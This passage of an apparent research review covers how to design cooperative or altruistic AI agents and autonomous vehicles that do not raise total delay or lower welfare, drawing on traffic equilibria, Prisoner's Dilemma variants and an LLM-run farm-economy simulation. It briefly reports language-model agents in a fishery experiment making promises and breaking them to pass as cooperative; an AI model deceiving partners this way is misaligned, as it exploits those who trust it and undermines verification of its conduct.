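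On the three-link network the effect is reversed, even if few self-interested drivers change route. In one version, the slow link has a delay of 1.9 and altruists are half the traffic. If no self-interested driver changes route, the altruists reduce total delay slightly, from the all-selfish baseline of 2 to 1.9975. If half of the self-interested drivers are willing to switch, total delay rises to about 2.45, 22% above the baseline. Delay exceeds the baseline even when just 0.3% of them switch.

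## Designing cooperative agents that do not lower total welfare

On the three-link network, altruists do harm because each one judges a move by what it would save if nobody reacted. In Hill and colleagues' valley-shaped Prisoner's Dilemma, altruists can get stuck because none of them gains by changing strategy alone. A designer can make the agents less altruistic, put them under a planner that predicts how others will react, or have them cooperate only with agents that cooperate in return.

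### Giving less weight to other users' delay

Hill and Brown (2023), in *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, look for a level of altruism that suits a fleet of autonomous vehicles when the designer doesn't know the fleet's share of traffic. Each vehicle treats a link's delay as ℓ(x) + α·x·ℓ′(x), where α, the weight on the delay it causes others, runs from 0 (self-interested) to 1 (altruistic).

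Raising α helps in one situation and hurts in another. If the fleet is all of the traffic, a higher α brings total delay closer to the lowest possible. If the fleet is half of the traffic, a higher α raises the worst-case harm, which is 1 + αd/2 times the delay in the all-selfish baseline when delays are polynomials of degree at most d. Hill and Brown choose the α at which the two worst-case ratios are equal:

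1 + αd/2 = 1 / [1 + αd − d((1 + αd)/(1 + d))^(1 + 1/d)]

The right-hand side is the price of anarchy when every vehicle has weight α. With linear delays (d = 1), it simplifies to 4/[(1 + α)(3 − α)], and the equation becomes α³ − 7α + 2 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.29, which makes both ratios about 1.14. The table also gives solutions to the same equation for steeper delays.

| Degree of delay (d) | Chosen α | Both worst cases at that α | All selfish, compared with the optimum | Half full altruists, compared with all selfish |
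|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 1.26 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 3 |

The lower weight limits the sacrifice each agent will make. With linear delays and α = 0.29, an agent counts a link's delay as at most 1.29 times its real value. In the three-link network, when the slow link has a delay of 1.9, these agents stay on link 2 and total delay stays at 2. If the slow link's delay were 1.28, they would move to it, self-interested drivers would take their places, and total delay would rise to 2.28, 14% above the baseline.

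Agents with this weight still do much of the good that altruists do. On Pigou's network, self-interested drivers have a total delay of 1, and the minimum is 0.75. A large enough group of these agents brings the total down to about 0.83, achieving 70% of the possible improvement.

The two ratios that Hill and Brown balance have different baselines, however. One compares all-fleet traffic with the optimum, and the other compares mixed traffic with all-selfish traffic. A designer who only wanted to avoid doing worse than self-interested agents would set α to 0, which rules out that outcome. A weight of 0.29 makes sense for someone who will risk 14% more delay than people have now in return for a good result if the fleet takes over the roads. Someone more cautious could choose 0.1, which limits the harm at half adoption to 5% but allows delay up to 25% above the optimum at full adoption.

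The guarantee covers only series-parallel networks and requires the designer to know how steeply delays rise. Hill and Brown establish the exact worst-case harm only for fleets of up to half the traffic. For larger fleets, their upper limit keeps rising, towards 1.29 for linear delays, and they leave open how much harm can actually occur. The proof also relies on the same lemma as Brown's limit for full altruists, so it is incomplete when the two groups have different routes.

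The figure of 0.29 also does not apply to all other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 21, 1, 22 and 20, agents that give their partner's payoff 0.29 times the weight of their own keep yielding once about 79% of the population yields. If these agents make up 80% of the population and begin by yielding, average welfare is 17.92, about 10% below the baseline.

### When agents misjudge the delay they cause

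An agent can easily measure its own delay, but it has to estimate the delay it causes others. In *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions*, Li, Brown and Horowitz (2021) work out how altruistic a vehicle should be when that estimate may be wrong. In their model, drivers approaching a highway on-ramp can stay in their lane and merge with incoming cars, or move over to avoid them. When drivers are self-interested, too few of them move over.

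Li and colleagues proved that, as on the weaving ramp, altruists with accurate estimates do no harm but help only once they outnumber the drivers who would have moved over anyway. Any positive weight then lowers total delay, and with a weight of 0.29 their formula again gives 70% of the possible improvement.

Suppose every vehicle misestimates the delay it causes others by the same factor, between e₁ and e₂. For many ramps, the weight that minimises the worst-case delay is 1/√(e₁e₂). If the estimates could be anywhere from correct to four times too high, the best weight is 1/√4 = 0.5. The vehicles then act as if they had a weight between 0.5 and 2, and with enough of them on the road, they achieve at least eight ninths (about 89%) of the possible improvement. Full altruists with the same faulty estimates could act as if they had a weight of 4, and would achieve only about 64% in the worst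 case.

On some ramps, the best weight is higher because the damage from overestimates stops growing once every driver has moved over. In either case, the designer needs to know the range of the error, which may be hard to establish for AI agents estimating how much they inconvenience strangers.

Partial altruism also gives up some of the benefit in large fleets. In a numerical comparison on a weaving ramp, Wang and colleagues found that partly altruistic vehicles reduced total delay, but the delay levelled off above the minimum that centrally directed vehicles reached.

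### A planner that predicts how others will respond

In Stackelberg routing, as *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) describes it, a central authority takes the selfish response of the other travellers into account before it assigns routes to its own. The procedure has three steps:

1. List the ways of routing the controlled traffic.
2. For each one, work out where the self-interested traffic would settle.
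3. Choose the one with the lowest total delay after that response.

On the three links with a slow link at 1.9, suppose the planner controls the half of the traffic that can use only links 1 and 2. If it sends y of that traffic to the slow link, self-interested drivers refill link 2, and the total is 2 + 0.9y. The planner therefore does best by keeping all its traffic on link 2 (y = 0). The total then stays at 2, whereas altruists acting separately raise it to 2.9.

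The planner avoids the harm because it predicts that others will fill the space. Central control alone would not be enough here, since Yi and Wei's controller, which chooses at the same time as the human drivers, does no better than separate altruists.

In the valley-shaped Prisoner's Dilemma, a planner that directs all the cooperative agents can raise the average payoff. It doesn't need to predict how self-interested agents will respond, because they always take. When 60% of agents are cooperative, the average payoff is 16.28 if they all yield and 20 if they all take. Every split in between gives less than 20, so the planner has them all take. Altruists who decide separately and start by yielding would stay at 16.28.

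Separate agents can avoid this trap without a planner if they know what share of the population yields. They should yield only when that share is above 94.4%, where welfare passes the all-selfish baseline. An ordinary altruist uses the turning point of 47.2%. If 60% of the population were yielding, agents with the higher threshold would all go back to taking, and welfare would dip to 15.99 before climbing to 20.

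### What a planner can guarantee

In the standard traffic model, a planner never has to do worse than the all-selfish baseline on any network, because it can route its vehicles as self-interested drivers would have gone. But it cannot always do better. On Wang and colleagues' weaving ramp, total delay stays flat over a long range, and when it does start to fall, the delay of the planner's own vehicles rises considerably.

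How close a planner can get to the optimum depends on the network. Brown summarises the research results as positive for simple networks and negative for complex ones. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) gives a strategy for networks of any shape with linear delays, and a bound on the price of anarchy. As the share of autonomous cars approaches zero, this bound approaches the one for human drivers alone.

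That strategy extends an older one called SCALE, which takes the best routing of all traffic and sends the controlled vehicles along those routes in the same proportions. SCALE is easier to compute because it doesn't require predicting how other drivers will respond, but it can increase total delay on some networks. On the three links, the best routing of all traffic would put 5% of the restricted traffic on the slow link. If a fleet followed this plan, self-interested drivers would refill link 2, and total delay would be 2.045, about 2% above the baseline.

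Sending that 5% to the slow link would save 0.0025 if nobody reacted, but would add 0.045, or 18 times as much, if everyone did. A planner should therefore leave its traffic where it is unless it is about 95% confident that nobody will react.

The planner also has to control all the cooperative agents. Suppose two companies each direct half of the population in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one company's agents yield while the other's take, the average payoff falls from 20 to 16, so neither company will yield first. A single planner would have everyone yield, raising the average to 21. The companies could try to agree on a joint policy, but they would have to trust each other to carry it out.

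### Predicting the effect of the first few agents

Fully predicting how everyone will respond may be impractical for a large network. Yi and Wei's test for harm is simpler and applies to the first few altruists on a network with linear delays, under some technical conditions.

The designer first calculates the equilibrium when all drivers are selfish, then finds the route where one more driver would add the least to total delay if no one else changed route. If no selfish driver uses that route, the first altruists will take it. The designer then adds the extra delay each altruist accepts to the change in everyone else's combined delay after they have adjusted. If the sum is positive, a small group of altruists raises total delay.

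One of Yi and Wei's examples is a network like the one in Braess's paradox, with an added direct road. The figures below are calculated from their delay functions. When all drivers are selfish, each has a delay of 13.89, and nobody uses the direct road, which takes 18.3. An altruist that switches to it adds 4.41 to its own delay but saves the other drivers only 4.38 between them after they change routes in response, so total delay rises by 0.03. If the others kept their routes, they would save at least 4.89, which is why the switch looks worthwhile. As more altruists join, total delay keeps rising until they make up about 5% of traffic, although the increase is under 0.1%.

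Yi and Wei proved that the share of altruists does not affect total delay if every route takes equally long when empty and every link's delay grows with the same power of traffic. Under these conditions, altruists rank the routes exactly as self-interested drivers do.

### Cooperating only with agents that cooperate

Suppose agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 21, 1, 22 and 20 can recognise one another. They yield to each other and take from everyone else. If they make up a share p of the population, a fraction p² of all pairs consists of two cooperative agents, who earn 21 each. Everyone in the other pairs earns 20. Average welfare is therefore

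20 + p²,

which is never below the baseline. At 60% it is 20.36, compared with 16.28 if the same agents yield to everyone. Nobody loses, since self-interested agents still earn 20.

This design is vulnerable to recognition errors. Suppose a cooperative agent mistakes a self-interested agent for a cooperative one with probability ε. Each mistake lowers the pair's total from 40 to 23, and average welfare falls by 17εp(1 − p). The benefit disappears when ε reaches p/[17(1 − p)].

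| Share of cooperative agents | Gain with perfect recognition | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 30% | 0.09 | 2.5% |
| 60% | 0.36 | 8.8% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 53% |

Recognition has to be most accurate when cooperative agents are rare, which is also when they have had the least practice. When 60% of agents are cooperative, the people they act for start to lose at an error rate of about 7.9%, slightly lower than the rate at which the population as a whole starts to lose. The error rate may also rise over time, because a self-interested agent earns 22 instead of 20 each time it passes as cooperative. Deceptive agents in the fishery experiment made promises and then broke them, which shows that language models can pass as cooperative.

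Failing to recognise a fellow cooperator can reduce total welfare even more. If one agent yields while its partner takes by mistake, the pair gets 23 instead of 42. When each agent makes this mistake independently with probability φ, the gain shrinks from p² to p²(1 − φ)(1 − 18φ). It disappears when φ reaches about 5.6%, even if every agent is cooperative.

A designer can greatly reduce the loss from these mistakes by having the agents confirm that they recognize each other before either one yields. If the confirmation fails, both take, and the pair loses only 2. But this helps only with missed recognition, since a good enough impostor could complete the confirmation too.

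Conditional cooperation can also lower total welfare. In the hill-shaped Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 6 and 2, a lone yielder raises the pair's total. A population that is half altruists averages 3 if the altruists yield to everyone, but 2.25 if they yield only to one another. Conditional cooperation therefore suits games in which a lone yielder lowers the total.

It is also hard to apply on a road or an open server, where an agent that gives up its place can't choose who takes it. The operator would need a reservation system that passes the place to another cooperative agent.

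### How altruists can become conditional cooperators

Agents may not need an explicit rule to cooperate conditionally. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* models agents that know how altruistic their partners are. Each agent gives a weight w to its partner's payoff and 1 − w to its own. It prefers to yield to a partner that yields if w is above (T − R)/(T − S), and to take from a partner that takes if w is below (P − S)/(T − S). An agent whose weight is between these two values meets both conditions, so it cooperates conditionally.

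For payoffs of 21, 1, 22 and 20, the range runs from 0.05 to 0.90, so it includes agents that weigh both payoffs equally. The range exists only if P − S is larger than T − R, which is also the condition for total welfare to form a valley. In the hill-shaped game with payoffs 3, 1, 6 and 2, agents with weights between 0.2 and 0.6 do the opposite, yielding to takers and taking from yielders.

Even when two conditional cooperators know each other's weights, they sometimes fail to cooperate in the model, because both yielding and both taking are equilibria. Agents therefore also need a shared rule for choosing the better equilibrium.

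In simulations of 10,000 agents whose weights evolved, unconditional cooperators spread when there were few self-interested agents, because they then did slightly better than conditional cooperators. But they were easy to exploit, so self-interested agents multiplied. Conditional cooperators then recovered because they withheld cooperation from the exploiters. A developer who releases conditional agents into a population with few self-interested agents should therefore watch for users or updates that remove the condition because it seems unnecessary.

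### Agents that enforce a norm

A stronger form of conditional cooperation is to refuse to deal with agents that don't cooperate, and with any agent willing to deal with them. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, tested this with a simulated economy of 100 farms run by OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Half grew barley and half grew hops. In each round, a barley farm met a hops farm, and if both agreed to trade, they made beer. Each farm then decided how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion.

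Farms that invested more were more likely to pass on their written rules, so competition favoured selfishness. Each round, 40 farms closed and others replaced them, and the language model revised every farm's rules. Chassang compared four sets of starting rules, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each:

- Altruists gave at least half of their beer to humans and could trade with anyone.
- Enforcers did the same but refused partners not committed to giving at least 40%.
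- Norm enforcers also refused partners that had no such rule about their own partners.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers relaxed their trading rules when average giving fell below 40%, and gave only 30% themselves when their partner had made no commitment to share.

| Starting rules | Beer produced | Beer given to humans | Share given to humans | Completed trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
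| Enforcers | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Norm enforcers | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcers | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Pragmatic norm enforcers gave humans 83% more beer than altruists did, but total production was 23% lower because farms refused so many trades. Whether enforcement helped therefore depends on which of the two we measure. Chassang did not test an all-selfish population, but it would presumably have accepted nearly every trade, and so produced about as much beer as the altruists while giving humans none. Compared with that population, enforcement would then also lower total production but give humans more beer.

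Giving declined under every rule. Among altruists, enforcers and norm enforcers, the share given to humans had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. Pragmatic norm enforcers gave more than the other groups throughout, but with only ten runs per group, their lead over the other enforcers in total giving was borderline statistically significant.

Chassang's mathematical model explains why strict enforcers are vulnerable. If enforcers give away half of their output and trade only with each other, selfish farms grow faster once they exceed a third of the population. Enforcers would need more than two thirds to regain control. The model's pragmatic agents stop giving when their share falls below a similar threshold, so selfish farms cannot outgrow them. But while pragmatic agents are in the minority, they act much like selfish ones and do little good.

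The experiment also assumed that agents could read one another's rules before trading. Chassang notes that even if a company publishes its AI's principles, others may struggle to verify that the AI applies them in every decision. For real agents, a record of past behaviour may be better evidence, although it takes time to build and a patient exploiter can fake it.

### Checks before deployment

1. Define the baseline. Compare the cooperative agents with self-interested agents in the same roles, with the same options, and count the payoffs of the people they act for.
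2. Test how the agents really behave, since the guarantees for altruists don't cover agents that always give way.
3. If agents meet in pairs and have two options, measure the pair's total with no yielders, one and two. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can do harm only if the first yielder lowers the total. In a game like Chicken, check that two yielders don't leave the resource unused.
4. If there are more options, find out who would take each place the agents give up. Give them the same options as everyone else where possible, and allow every combination of stages. These are Hill and Brown's 2024 conditions, and they remove the largest known losses, though small ones remain possible.
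5. Choose a remedy that fits. Use a planner if one organisation controls the agents and can predict the response. Use conditional cooperation if a lone yielder does harm and recognition errors are well below the break-even rate. On a congested network where neither is possible, give others' delay a low weight.
6. Start the agents on self-interested behaviour, and let them yield only when the evidence favours it.
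7. Run a trial at several shares of cooperative agents, including about half, alongside an all-selfish control group. Continue long enough for others to adapt, and record each group's results separately.
8. Decide in advance how far total welfare may fall below the control group before the agents return to self-interested behaviour, and make sure they can all switch together.
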